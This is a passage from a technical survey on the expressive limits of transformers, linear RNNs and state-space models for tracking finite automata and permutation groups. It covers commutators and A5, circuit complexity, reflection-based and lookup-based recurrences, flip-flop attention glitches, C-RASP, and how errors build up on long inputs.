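Soluble monoids are those built from resettable memories and counters. Groups can be tested more directly, using commutators. The commutator of two permutations a and b is the result of doing a, then b, then undoing a, then undoing b. It leaves everything in place if the order of a and b makes no difference. A group is soluble if taking commutators, then commutators of those, and so on, leaves only the permutation that moves nothing after a fixed number of rounds.

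With four objects, it takes three rounds of commutators to leave only the identity, the permutation that moves nothing. The first round produces only even permutations. The second produces only the identity and double swaps, such as exchanging 1 with 2 and 3 with 4. Double swaps commute with each other, so the third round produces only the identity.

With five objects the process need never end. Let a send 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, and let b send 3 to 4, 4 to 5 and 5 to 3. Following each number through a, b, undo a, undo b gives

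$$1\to1,\qquad 2\to3,\qquad 3\to5,\qquad 5\to2,\qquad 4\to4$$

The resulting commutator is also a cycle of three, so it can be used in a further commutator, and so on. The construction needs two cycles of three that share exactly one object, which requires five objects. Among four objects, two cycles of three always share at least two. A5 is the smallest group that is not soluble.

In the 1980s David Barrington proved that the word problem of every finite non-soluble group is complete for NC¹, the class of problems that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve. The proof uses the commutator as an AND gate. One string of permutations multiplies out to a cycle of three, a, if a statement P is true, and to the identity if P is false. A second string does the same for a statement Q and another cycle of three, b. The proof joins the string for P, the string for Q, a string that undoes a if P is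 true, and a string that undoes b if Q is true, in that order. If either statement is false, the other's permutations cancel and the product is the identity. If both are true, the product is the commutator of a and b, which are chosen so that it is also a cycle of three.

A NOT gate is simpler, since appending the inverse of a turns "a if true, identity if false" into "identity if true, inverse of a if false". Relabelling the objects turns any cycle of three into any other, so the output of one gate can serve as the input of the next. Each level of AND gates makes the string four times as long, so a circuit of depth log₂ n becomes a string of about n² permutations. Anything that multiplies permutations of five objects can therefore evaluate every circuit of this kind. With four objects, the gates stop working after a few levels because the commutators all become the identity.

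### What a fixed number of layers rules out

A linear RNN looks as if it ought to cope, since it updates a state at every symbol. Merrill and colleagues showed why the common ones do not, by writing the state without the recurrence:

$$h_i = \sum_{j\le i} A(x_i)\,A(x_{i-1})\cdots A(x_{j+1})\;b(x_j)$$

TC⁰ circuits, which have constant depth and can count, can add up a long list of numbers, so whether they can compute a linear recurrence depends on whether they can compute the products of its transition matrices. If the matrix is the same at every step, as in the early state-space model S4, each product is a power of one matrix, which TC⁰ circuits can compute. If the matrices are diagonal, as in Mamba, each product only requires multiplying the entries at each diagonal position, which is also in TC⁰. The functions between the layers are in TC⁰ too, and so is any fixed number of TC⁰ layers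 applied in sequence. These models are therefore in the same class as transformers of fixed depth, and if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, neither kind can solve the S5 word problem at every length. This is consistent with an earlier claim that linear state-space models can simulate any RNN, because that claim assumed an unlimited number of layers.

The proof lets the number of bits grow with log n, and it assumes that the formula above gives the same answer as running the recurrence step by step. Rounding can make the two differ, as in the parity example built on rounding errors.

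Santoni (2026), in *Yggdrasil*, proves without any conjecture about circuits that no stack of diagonal layers can track A5 if each layer reaches only finitely many states. Each entry of the state follows a rule $z \mapsto az + b$. In the commutator of two such rules the multipliers cancel, which leaves a shift $z \mapsto z + c$. Shifts commute, so for one layer, taking commutators a second time leaves only the identity. Each further layer adds only a fixed number of rounds, whereas the commutators of A5 generate all of A5 however many times the step is repeated. The proof requires the rules to hold exactly, so this theorem too does not cover rounding inside the loop.

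Merrill and colleagues then trained models on three groups of 60 elements each: A5, addition modulo 60, and A4 × Z5, which pairs even permutations of four objects with a counter modulo 5. This last group is soluble, but the order of multiplication matters. Because the groups are equally large, differences in difficulty should come from the multiplication rule alone. The models had to give the running product at every position, which provides more feedback than a single answer at the end. For each sequence length, the researchers recorded the fewest layers a model needed to get at least 90 per cent of test sequences right.

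A simple nonlinear RNN needed one layer for all three groups, whatever the sequence length. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the A5 sequences got longer, as the theory predicts, and transformers needed at least as many as S4 and Mamba. Mamba2 behaved the same way on S5 in the experiment by Schöne and colleagues described earlier.

These models also needed more layers for longer sequences of A4 × Z5, which the circuit argument does not predict, since that group's word problem is in TC⁰. Merrill and colleagues could not tell whether the architectures lack a solution or training fails to find it. For Mamba, the parity results suggest that the architecture lacks one. Its multipliers are never negative, so it cannot compute parity or count modulo 5 at every length.

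Diagonal models handle order poorly even in soluble groups. Diagonal matrices commute, so their product is the same in any order, and only the added terms $b(x_t)$ can carry information about which symbol came first. In *On the Expressiveness and Length Generalization of Selective State-Space Models*, Terzić, Hersche and colleagues (2024) tested this with complex multipliers on two soluble groups of 60 elements each, training on sequences of up to 90 symbols and testing on up to 600. The best diagonal model scored 100 per cent on the commutative group, but only 61 per cent on the symmetries of a regular 30-sided polygon, where order matters.

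### Building permutations out of reflections

The circuit argument no longer applies once the transition matrix is both non-diagonal and dependent on the input. Merrill and colleagues tried the most direct version, in which a layer turns each symbol into an unrestricted full matrix. Each matrix can encode the automaton's transitions for that symbol as 0s and 1s, so the layer can recognise any regular language. In their experiment, the model learned A5 with one layer, as the RNN did. It can still be trained in parallel, but multiplying full matrices takes a lot of computation.

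Reflections are a cheaper way to get permutations. DeltaNet's transition matrix with β = 2 is a reflection, $I - 2uu^\top$, and the swap of two entries shown earlier works for any pair. To swap entries i and j, take $u = (e_i - e_j)/\sqrt2$, where $e_i$ has a 1 in place i and 0s elsewhere. Then

$$(I-2uu^\top)h \;=\; h-(h_i-h_j)(e_i-e_j)$$

Entry i becomes $h_i - (h_i - h_j) = h_j$, entry j becomes $h_j + (h_i - h_j) = h_i$, and the others do not change. For example, with i = 1 and j = 3, (1, 2, 3, 4, 5) becomes (3, 2, 1, 4, 5). One DeltaNet layer can therefore follow any sequence of single swaps.

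S5 also contains permutations that take more than one swap. Moving every ball one box to the left, and the first ball to the end, takes four: boxes 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 3 and 4, then 4 and 5. In general a cycle of m objects takes m − 1 swaps. Siems, Carstensen and colleagues (2025), in *DeltaProduct*, therefore let the layer make several DeltaNet updates for each symbol. With n updates, the transition matrix is

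$$A(x_t)=(I-\beta_{t,n}k_{t,n}k_{t,n}^\top)\cdots(I-\beta_{t,1}k_{t,1}k_{t,1}^\top)$$

Each factor has its own learned key and β. Setting a factor's β to 0 skips it, so the model can use fewer factors for an easy symbol. No factor stretches a vector, so repeated multiplication cannot make the state grow out of control. Grazzi and colleagues proved that one layer with n factors can handle any group whose elements each move at most n + 1 objects.

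Siems and colleagues trained on sequences of up to 128 permutations and tested on up to 512. Permutations of three objects needed two factors and S5 needed four, as the theorem suggests. S4 and A5 needed only two, fewer than the theorem suggests, because both can be represented as rotations in three dimensions, and any such rotation is a product of two reflections. The 24 rotations of a cube permute its four long diagonals in every possible way, so they are a copy of S4, and the 60 rotations of a regular dodecahedron are a copy of A5. A network with two factors can therefore store the state as the orientation of a solid instead of a list of objects.

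One of the networks trained on S4 seems to have learned this. Siems and colleagues examined the β values for all 24 permutations and found a head (one of the parallel units in the layer) in which both factors had β close to 2, so both were reflections. More than 95 per cent of the variation in that head's keys lay in three dimensions.

Adding layers helped much less than adding factors. The paper proves that two DeltaNet layers with one factor each can handle permutations of three objects, but in training two layers did badly and three were needed. Even five layers did not learn permutations of four objects (S4). With β restricted to between 0 and 1, no number of factors was enough, even at the training lengths.

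Using n factors per token takes as much computation as running the recurrence over a sequence n times as long, so the recurrence for S5 takes about four times the computation of DeltaNet's and has extra keys and values to store. It is still linear and trains in parallel. On ordinary text, the extra factors improved prediction only modestly at equal model size.

### Looking the matrix up

A layer can also choose among a small set of learned matrices instead of building each permutation from reflections. Terzić and colleagues do this in SD-SSM, which stores k full matrices, between 5 and 20 in their experiments. For every symbol, the layer computes k weights that add up to 1, takes the weighted sum of the matrices, and rescales the columns of the result to keep the state stable. If nearly all the weight goes to one matrix, the layer is effectively looking up that matrix in a table.

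Their hardest test used very short training sequences. Three kinds of model, each with a state of 128 numbers, learned A5 from sequences of at most four to eight symbols, and the test used sequences of up to 500. The scores are percentages, from the best of three runs:

| Longest training sequence | Simple RNN | LSTM | SD-SSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.1 | 14.7 | 31.5 |
| 5 | 26.1 | 66.9 | 83.3 |
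| 6 | 85.4 | 97.6 | 97.2 |
| 7 | 99.4 | 99.9 | 99.4 |
| 8 | 99.9 | 100 | 100 |

Training sequences of eight symbols are enough for a linear RNN to learn a rule that holds at 500 symbols, and with training sequences of four or five symbols SD-SSM did better than either nonlinear network. However, the models overfitted easily, and Terzić and colleagues validated them on sequences of up to 40 symbols, so sequences longer than eight had some influence on the result, though not through the gradients. The final readout also mattered, since replacing the linear readout with a small nonlinear network lowered the best score on a modular arithmetic task from 99.9 to 71.9 per cent.

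Training with full matrices is slow. For a single layer with a state of only 64 numbers, one training step on 16 sequences of length 512 took 27 seconds with the parallel method and 77 seconds without it. At length 64, the parallel method was no faster.

Yggdrasil (Santoni, November 2026) stores a very large table of transitions but reads only a small part of it at each step. Its first layer stores one transition for each symbol. Each later layer stores $2^D$ transitions at the leaves of a binary tree and selects one with $D$ yes-or-no comparisons. These comparisons use the current symbol and the state of the layer below, but not the layer's own earlier state. Each layer's update is therefore linear in its own state, so training can process the whole sequence in parallel, one layer at a time.

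For S5 the first layer is already enough. Let $\Pi_x$ be the matrix that permutes five entries as symbol x prescribes, and let v = (−2, −1, 0, 1, 2). The update is

$$h_t=\Pi_{x_t}h_{t-1}+\Pi_{x_t}v-v,\qquad h_0=0$$

Adding v to both sides gives $h_t + v = \Pi_{x_t}(h_{t-1} + v)$. So $h_t + v$ is the list v in its current order, and since its five entries are all different, it gives the position of each object. The numbers are small integers, so there is no rounding error at any input length. The tree is necessary for automata that sometimes overwrite their state and sometimes keep it, depending on what came before.

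Santoni also ran a broad comparison on these groups, training all models on sequences of 3 to 40 symbols and testing them on sequences of 40 to 256. Santoni chose each model's size through a search and reported scores from the best of three runs, selected on validation data.

| Model | S5 | A5 |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.008 | 0.017 |
| LSTM | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| Transformer | 0.010 | 0.031 |
| Mamba2 | 0.010 | 0.017 |
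| Gated DeltaNet | 0.018 | 0.999 |
| DeltaProduct, two factors | 0.688 | 0.999 |
| DeltaProduct, four factors | 0.935 | 1.000 |
| PD-SSM | 0.009 | 0.020 |
| Yggdrasil | 1.000 | 0.980 |

Gated DeltaNet solves A5 but is barely above guessing on S5. Circuit complexity does not explain the difference, since both are complete for NC¹. The two-factor DeltaProduct also does better on A5, but by a smaller margin. The reason may be that A5 is isomorphic to a group of three-dimensional rotations and S5 is not, but nobody has checked this for Gated DeltaNet.

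PD-SSM is the other odd case, because it scored no better than guessing even though its architecture in theory suits S5 perfectly. Its transition matrices have one non-zero entry in each column, like an automaton's transition table. The search may partly explain the low score. It allowed each model only eight trials on one random seed, so a low score is weak evidence against an architecture.

Yggdrasil's largest model for text takes up 681 MB, while ordinary models that read the same number of weights per step take up about 1.5 MB. Santoni concedes that ordinary models with comparable storage predict text better, although they must read every weight at every step. The experiments only go up to 470,000 weights read per symbol, so it is unknown whether the design works at the size of a language model.

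### Putting the nonlinearity back

An ordinary nonlinear RNN solves S5 without any of this, as the LSTM's score shows. Its problem is that it has to work through a sequence one step at a time, and that older designs predict text badly. Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *M²RNN*, blame the poor prediction on the small state and not on the nonlinearity. They give a nonlinear RNN a state matrix H like DeltaNet's:

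$$Z_t=\tanh(H_{t-1}W+k_tv_t^\top),\qquad H_t=f_tH_{t-1}+(1-f_t)Z_t$$

Here W is a learned matrix that does not depend on the input, and the gate $f_t$, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the old state is kept. They prove that this layer can represent whatever an ordinary nonlinear RNN can, including every regular language.

The state-tracking experiment in the paper uses permutations of three objects, which form a soluble group, so it is much easier than the problem that motivates it. After training at length 128, the new layer stayed at 99.5 per cent or better up to length 512. A gated DeltaProduct with two factors was nearly perfect up to 256 and then got worse, and Gated DeltaNet did not learn the task. This supports the claim that nonlinear recurrences stay more accurate on longer inputs, but it provides no evidence about S5.

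The layer cannot train in parallel along the sequence. Others have tried to parallelise nonlinear RNNs by treating all the steps as one system of equations and solving it with Newton's method. Mishra and colleagues object that this takes a lot of memory and that nobody knows in advance how many iterations a given model will need. They instead use the slow layer sparingly, replacing a single recurrent layer with it in a hybrid of attention and Gated DeltaNet layers. Training throughput stayed within 6 per cent of the original, and the model with 7 billion parameters predicted Wikipedia text better (a perplexity of 13.07 instead of 13.51, where lower is better).

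The fixed-point method of Schöne and colleagues repeats a linear model until its output settles, so it can use more passes on harder inputs. After training on S5 sequences of 32 elements, their model used extra passes to solve sequences of up to 128. In their experiment with mixed sequences, some models trained on data with 2 per cent hard permutations could handle test data with 50 per cent. Training became reliable at about 10 per cent. If hard updates are as rare in ordinary text as Schöne and colleagues conjecture, a model may need few sequential passes to learn from it.

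### Shortcuts in transformers

A transformer could copy an RNN by using one layer per symbol, but no practical transformer is that deep. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) define a shortcut as a solution whose number of layers grows more slowly than the input length. To exclude giant lookup tables, they look for shortcuts whose width grows only polynomially.

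A transformer can simulate any finite automaton with a number of layers that grows with the logarithm of the input length, by combining steps in pairs as parallel linear RNNs do. In the first layer, each position combines its own permutation with the one just before it. In the second, each position combines its result with the result from two places back, which covers four permutations. The third layer does the same with the result from four places back, which covers eight. The reach doubles with every layer, so ten layers cover 1,024 permutations and sixteen cover 65,536. The layers do not need to be wide. For an automaton with q states, attention has to carry on the order of q numbers, and the network after it needs on the order of q² units.

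For soluble automata, Liu and colleagues prove that a constant number of layers is enough at any length. The method is the cascade of counters and memories that gave the fan its shortcut. Some automata have still shorter shortcuts. A walker on a line of n cells with a wall at each end needs only two layers, however long the line is. For non-soluble automata, a constant number of layers cannot suffice unless TC⁰ equals NC¹. (The paper gives 60 as the smallest number of states in a non-soluble automaton. That is the number of elements in A5, and the five-state automaton that follows one ball is already non-soluble.)

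In their experiments, transformers with up to 16 layers learned 19 automata from sequences of length 100. For each automaton, including A5 and S5, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99 per cent accuracy, though harder groups needed more layers. A sequence of length 100 needs only seven rounds of pairing, so these results do not conflict with the impossibility result. They show that training can find a shortcut for S5, but not reliably, as accuracy fluctuated and sometimes fell during training. When the training data gave the state at only a few positions, transformers often failed where an LSTM did not. Shortcuts also failed on sequences longer than those in training, which is consistent with the transformer's scores in Santoni's comparison.

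The impossibility theorem concerns a fixed network and inputs of unlimited length. In theory, a transformer with 32 layers has enough depth to compose far more permutations, pair by pair, than any context window holds. If it fails at a few thousand, the cause is more likely to be the solution that training found than a lack of depth. Theorists have also studied transformers whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length, for instance by running the same layers more times on a longer input. Mishra and colleagues cite a 2025 result by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal that such growth takes transformers beyond TC⁰. The added depth requires more sequential computation, but only one extra round each time the input doubles.

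*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* gives the exact boundary mentioned earlier for transformers of fixed depth. Its idealised transformers, which use averaging hard attention and logarithmic precision, recognise the soluble regular languages and no other regular languages. The paper proves unconditionally that they can recognise every soluble regular language, by stacking the blocks for counters and memories described earlier. The proof that they can recognise no others assumes that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different.

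The positive half also strengthens the constant-depth result of Liu and colleagues. Their construction uses a different network for each input length, and one part of it gets wider as the input grows because it stores the remainder for every possible count. The new construction uses a single network with fixed weights for every length, and only the number of bits grows. A transformer of this idealised kind can solve A4 × Z5 with a fixed number of layers, so the growing depth that Merrill and colleagues left unexplained in their experiment looks more like a failure of training than a limit on what transformers can express. Real transformers, however, use softmax attention, which spreads some weight over every position. With logarithmic precision, they too can recognise only soluble languages if the same conjecture holds, but nobody has shown that they can recognise all of them.

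## The flip-flop: remembering the last value written

If a lamp has separate on and off buttons, its state depends only on which button was pressed last. This is a flip-flop, the overwritable memory in the Krohn-Rhodes theorem. It involves no counting or permutations. A small recurrent network can learn it without error, but transformers usually keep making rare mistakes.

In 2023 Liu, Ash and colleagues, who also wrote the study of shortcuts, turned the flip-flop into a language in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*. Each string is a sequence of instructions, each followed by a bit. The instruction w writes the bit to memory, i means ignore the bit, and r reads the memory, so the bit after r must equal the bit after the latest w. Every string begins with a write and ends with a read.

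| Pair | w 1 | i 0 | r 1 | w 0 | i 1 | i 1 | r 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This string is in the language. It would not be if its last bit were 1, even though the two preceding bits and most of the bits in the string are 1s.

The flip-flop's transition monoid has three elements: set to 0, set to 1, and do nothing. The order of these operations matters, and none of them undoes a write. It is the smallest monoid with both properties. The flip-flop is aperiodic, but it is not r-trivial because the stored bit can go from 0 to 1 and back.

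### One gate against one lookup

Suppose that each pair arrives as a single symbol. One gated recurrent unit is then enough:

$$h_t = a_t\,h_{t-1} + b_t$$

On a write, $a_t = 0$ and $b_t$ is 1 for the bit 1 and −1 for the bit 0. On any other pair, $a_t = 1$ and $b_t = 0$. On the string above, the state is 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1, and it would stay exact over a million ignored pairs. Training has to push $a_t$ very close to its limit of 1 on ignored pairs, because at $a_t = 0.99$ only 1.8 per cent of the stored value would be left after 400 of them. If instructions and bits arrive separately, the network must also store the last instruction, which makes four states.

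An LSTM's gates let it replace the stored value on a write and keep it otherwise. Gated DeltaNet does the same with one fixed key, setting β to 1 on a write and to 0 otherwise.

A transformer has to find the latest write again at every read. Liu and colleagues give a construction with two layers of one head each. In the first layer, each bit looks at the symbol before it and marks itself if that symbol is w. In the second, the read attends to the latest marked bit, using for position j the score

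$$c\left(m_j + \frac{j}{T}\right)$$

where $m_j$ is 1 for a marked bit and 0 otherwise, and T is the length of the string. Two neighbouring positions differ by only c/T, and the latest write may have a great many rivals, so c grows about as fast as T log T. This gives a different set of weights for each length.

With one set of weights for all lengths, the scores stay within some range, say from −s to s. The largest attention weight that a single position can get is then

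$$\frac{e^{2s}}{e^{2s} + T - 1}$$

For s = 4 this is 85 per cent at length 512, 23 per cent at 10,000 and 3 per cent at 100,000. The network can compensate for the loss by giving ignored bits a value of zero and rescaling what remains. Older writes are harder to remove because they carry real values, many of which are wrong.

Making attention pick a single position does not solve the problem either. Liu and colleagues examine one attention head that receives its position as a plain number. Its score includes a term $u\,t\,j$, where t is the position of the query, j is that of the key, and u depends on the weights. Near the end of a long string, this term can outgrow all the others. If u is positive, then after one write and a long run of ignored symbols, the head attends to the end of the string, where there is no write. If u is negative and a second write comes near the end, the head attends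 to the first write instead. Only u = 0 works at every length. If u differs even slightly from 0, the head will put all its attention on the wrong position in a long enough string.

### Attention glitches

Liu and colleagues then measured how often trained networks get a read wrong. Every string had 512 symbols, and in the training strings 80 per cent of the instructions were ignores, with the rest split evenly between writes and reads. The test strings came from the same distribution and from two others that make rare situations common:

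| Test strings | Ignores | Writes per string, on average | Reads tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training strings | 80% | 26 | 26,508 |
| Sparse | 98% | 3 to 4 | 353,875 |
| Dense | 10% | 115 | 345,781 |

Liu and colleagues' standard transformer had six layers and 19 million parameters. On strings like those in training, nearly every run that converged got all 26,508 reads right, so an ordinary held-out test would not have revealed a problem. On the sparse and dense strings, most runs made errors, and the error rate varied widely between random seeds and even within a single training run. They called these errors attention glitches. A one-layer LSTM with 133,000 parameters, trained on a twentieth of the data, made no errors in any of 100 runs.

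A short memory would explain mistakes on sparse strings, where the last write may be hundreds of symbols back, but not on dense strings. In dense strings the last write is usually only a few symbols back, but the model must distinguish it from over a hundred earlier writes.

The group looked for a remedy across 10,625 trained transformers. Attention sharpening, a training penalty for spread-out attention, cut the errors about tenfold but did not remove them, and some sharpened models put almost all their attention on the wrong write. Larger models brought no consistent gain, and more data of the same kind improved results on sparse strings but worsened them on dense ones. Training on a mixture that included sparse and dense strings worked far better than anything else, and 6 of 25 such runs made no detectable error. So a transformer of this size can learn the task at a fixed length if its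 training data include the rare cases, whereas the LSTM learned it without them.

Liu and colleagues suspected that glitches inside language models cause some of their mistakes about facts stated in the prompt. They did not test this hypothesis, and they said it is difficult even to state precisely.

### "Has it ever happened?" and "what happened last?"

Since then theorists have worked out what softmax attention can express at fixed precision, where the number of bits does not grow with the input. The answer is easiest to state in temporal logic, which describes a string by what holds at each position. The operator "past" takes a condition and is true if the condition held at some earlier position. The operator "since" takes two: "A since B" is true if B held at some earlier position and A has held at every position in between. The stored bit is 1 exactly when

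$$(\text{no write of } 0)\ \textbf{since}\ (\text{write of } 1)$$

*Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* (2026) restates the result that temporal logic with "since" defines exactly the star-free languages, which form the aperiodic level. With "past" alone, a formula can express whether a 1 was ever written, but not whether the latest write was a 1.

*Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* (Li and Cotterell, 2025) proves that fixed-precision softmax transformers without position information recognise exactly the languages definable with "past" as the only temporal operator. These are the r-trivial languages, so the transformers cannot recognise the flip-flop or brackets nested to a limited depth.

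Even "past" takes some care at fixed precision. If n earlier positions qualify, each gets a weight of 1/n, which rounds to zero once n is large enough. In the following example the format is so coarse that attention works only when a single earlier position qualifies:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event here? | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| First head: was there an earlier event? | no | yes | yes | no (wrong) | no (wrong) |
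| Event here, and first head gives yes | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Second head: is there a yes earlier in the row above? | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Either head gives yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The first head fails when there are too many events. This also means that only a limited number of positions get a yes in the third row, so the second head, which takes over where the first fails, never has too many positions to attend to.

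The proof that such transformers can do no more than this assumes that each attention weight is rounded before the values are added up, which leaves only a limited number of weights above zero. Fast attention software often goes through the string once instead, keeping a running numerator and a running denominator and dividing at the end. Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud (2026), in *A Compositional Theory of Causally Masked Transformers*, show that the r-trivial bound no longer holds when these sums use ordinary floating-point numbers, added from left to right. A term can then vanish in the denominator and still alter the numerator, which provides a kind of memory that the bound rules out. In a format with two significant digits, for example, a denominator of 100 plus 1 is still 100, but a numerator of 3 plus 1 becomes 4. Nowak and colleagues prove that these transformers recognise only star-free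 languages, and all of them if the layers may be connected freely enough. They cannot recognise parity with either method. The r-trivial bound therefore depends on how the sums are computed, though nobody has shown that training finds weights that exploit the running sums.

### Programs that count

Theorists also study mixed precision, where the sums inside attention are accurate and everything else has a fixed number of bits. Attention can then hold a count. Transformers of this kind match C-RASP, a small programming language in which a program can count the positions so far that meet some condition, compare sums of such counts, and combine the results with "and", "or" and "not". Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, give a program for brackets nested at most two deep. In words, it is:

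```
opens  = number of "(" so far
closes = number of ")" so far
fine   = (opens - closes is 0, 1 or 2)
faults = number of positions so far where fine is false
accept = (faults = 0) and (opens = closes)
```

On the string (()))( it runs as follows:

| Symbol | ( | ( | ) | ) | ) | ( |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| opens | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| closes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| fine | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
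| faults | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| accept | no | no | no | yes | no | no |

The string ends with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, but the program rejects it because it keeps a record of the fault at the fifth symbol. The language is not r-trivial, because the depth keeps returning to 0. C-RASP can therefore recognise languages beyond the r-trivial level.

It does not include the flip-flop. A program can count the writes of 0 and the writes of 1, but neither number tells it which came last. Yang and colleagues turn this into an exact test. Take a group of states that can all reach one another, and try to give every state q a number V(q) and every symbol x a number E(x) such that

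$$V(\text{next state}) = V(\text{state}) + E(\text{symbol})$$

for every move within the group. For brackets this works with V equal to the depth and E equal to 1 or −1. In the flip-flop, writing a 1 when the bit is already 1 changes nothing, so E(write 1) = 0. But the same symbol takes the machine from 0 to 1, so V(0) = V(1), and the count cannot tell the two states apart. Counts that break the rule are no help, because a long enough string pushes them past every threshold in the program and the comparisons stop changing. If a first round of counts separates only some of the states, the next round can use those results as conditions. The language is in C-RASP exactly when this process ends up separating all the states that it should, and an algorithm can decide that in polynomial time.

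By this test, the set of strings of a's and b's that contain bb is outside C-RASP because, as with the flip-flop, reading an a when the previous symbol was not b changes nothing. The language `(ab+aabb)*` is also outside, although the similar `(ab+bbaa)*` is inside (the plus sign means "or"). The block aabb is ab with another ab inserted in the middle. Any usable count must return to its starting value over both ab and aabb, so it must have the same value before and after the inserted ab, even though the machine is in two different states at those points.

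### Testing the prediction on 125 languages

Xinting Huang and others proved in 2025 that transformers, given an idealised form of training, generalise to longer inputs on every language in C-RASP. The claim that they fail to do so on languages outside C-RASP is empirical, and Yang and colleagues tested it in August 2026 on a much larger scale than anyone before.

Their suite has 125 regular languages. They generated 100 of them by sampling regular expressions from a probabilistic grammar, that is, a set of rules for building expressions in which each rule has a probability. They tuned these probabilities until the sample covered the classes they wanted to compare. The rest are examples from earlier work. An implementation of the decision procedure then sorted the languages into four groups:

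| Group | Example | Longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| r-trivial | `bba(c+a)*` | accurate |
| In C-RASP but not r-trivial | `(bbac)*` | accurate |
| Outside C-RASP, built from write-once memories and groups | `(cc)*` | fails |
| Outside C-RASP, all others | `(c+ba*)*` | fails |

The last example works as a flip-flop. It allows an a only if the most recent symbol other than a was a b, so b writes one value and c writes the other.

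For each language, Yang and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on 10,000 strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. The models had no position encodings. They had to give the machine's state after every symbol, but answered only at separators inserted between the symbols, so they could not read the state off the latest symbol. The separators matter for a language such as "ends in b", which is trivial when the last symbol is in view but becomes a flip-flop when symbols that don't change the state can follow it.

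On languages in C-RASP, accuracy stayed near 100 per cent well beyond the training lengths. On the other languages, it collapsed soon after length 50. The pattern held across random seeds and with ten times as much training data. It also held on 50 further languages with deeper nesting, where the training strings had up to 200 symbols.

Yang and colleagues chose their models in a way that favours success. From the settings that reached 100 per cent accuracy at the training lengths, they picked the one that was most accurate on the longest test strings, then tried up to 1,000 random initialisations to find five that again reached 100 per cent in training. This makes the failures outside C-RASP more convincing, but the successes inside it show only that some setting generalises, not that a typical training run would.

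Failure on `(cc)*` would be unsurprising after the results on parity. Of the four groups, the flip-flop-like languages separate C-RASP from the star-free class, and the second group separates it from the r-trivial class. On the second group, the results differ from those of Li and Cotterell, whose trained transformers failed to generalise on every language they tested outside the r-trivial class. Yang and colleagues point out that only three of those languages were in C-RASP, and that Li and Cotterell's task was to classify whole strings as in or out of the language, which provides less feedback than labelling the state at every position. Nobody has yet run both tasks on the same languages.

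All of this concerns transformers without position encodings. With position encodings, a head can attend to the previous symbol, so the transformer can recognise languages like "contains bb", but there is not yet a procedure for deciding whether a language belongs to this larger class. The evidence comes from comparing groups of languages, since the proportions in the suite come from a grammar tuned to fill those groups and an average over all 125 languages would mean little.

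### Every aperiodic language with non-negative eigenvalues

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* proves that for every aperiodic monoid, some Gated DeltaNet solves the word problem at fixed precision without extending β beyond its original range of 0 to 1. Every aperiodic machine is a cascade of flip-flops, and the Gated DeltaNet uses one layer for each. Between two layers, a feedforward network uses the input symbol and the bits stored so far to look up in a finite table whether the next flip-flop should write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. The Gated DeltaNet doesn't need negative eigenvalues because nothing has to alternate.

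In this respect, a linear RNN with non-negative eigenvalues, even a diagonal one such as Mamba, can express more than a mixed-precision transformer, and the difference also appears in trained models. In the same paper's experiments, Gated DeltaNets tracked overwritten variables accurately up to 64,000 updates, 250 times the training length, while transformers with rotary position encodings stayed accurate up to roughly ten times the training length.

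The transformers without position information failed on longer inputs even with write-once variables, which is harder to explain because these are r-trivial and therefore well inside C-RASP. Yang and colleagues found near-perfect generalisation on such languages, but they selected small models for generalisation, one language at a time, and tested them on strings of at most 500 symbols. The models that failed were far larger and were trained as ordinary language models, with no search for the run that generalised best.

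## Why trained state trackers drift on long inputs

Many of the models described so far can express an exact tracker and learn the task at the training lengths, yet fail on longer inputs. Training gets the weights only approximately right, so each update adds a small error to the state. Accuracy on a long input depends on whether later updates shrink these errors or carry them forward. Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, prove that an exact linear RNN tracker can only carry them forward.

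### Errors that never shrink

Suppose a network stores each state g of a machine as a point $c_g$. Some strings leave every state as it was, as three presses of the button do for the fan. An exact tracker must then bring every point back to itself. In a linear RNN, the effect of a whole string is again a matrix and a vector, $h \mapsto Ah + b$, so for any two states g and g′

$$Ac_g + b = c_g,\quad Ac_{g'} + b = c_{g'} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad A(c_g - c_{g'}) = c_g - c_{g'}$$

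The matrix leaves the difference between any two points unchanged, so an error in the direction of one of these differences is just as large after the string as before it. These are also the harmful directions, because they lead from one state's point towards another's.

A nonlinear update can escape this because it can act differently near different points. Take a machine with two states and a symbol that changes nothing. A linear RNN stores the states as 1 and −1 and applies h ↦ h. A nonlinear network applies h ↦ tanh(2h), which leaves 0.9575 and −0.9575 where they are. Now push each network's positive state 0.1 towards zero:

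| Updates since the push | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error, linear | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Error, tanh | 0.1 | 0.020 | 0.0035 | 0.0006 |

The function tanh(2h) is steep in the middle, which keeps the two states apart, and nearly flat at the ends, which shrinks errors. A linear function can't do both because its slope is the same everywhere.

Now suppose every update adds an error of 0.01. A linear state that starts at −1 reaches 0, halfway to the other state at +1, after 100 updates. The tanh state settles about 0.012 from its resting point and stays there however long the input is.

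The theorem doesn't matter where there is no error to correct, as with exact sign flips or Yggdrasil's small integers. A reset also helps because it sends every state to the same point, so a linear RNN can erase the accumulated error along with the old state. The theorem also doesn't specify how long an approximate tracker lasts. Gated DeltaNets with 275 million parameters stayed accurate on modular increments for 64,000 updates.

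### Spread and separation

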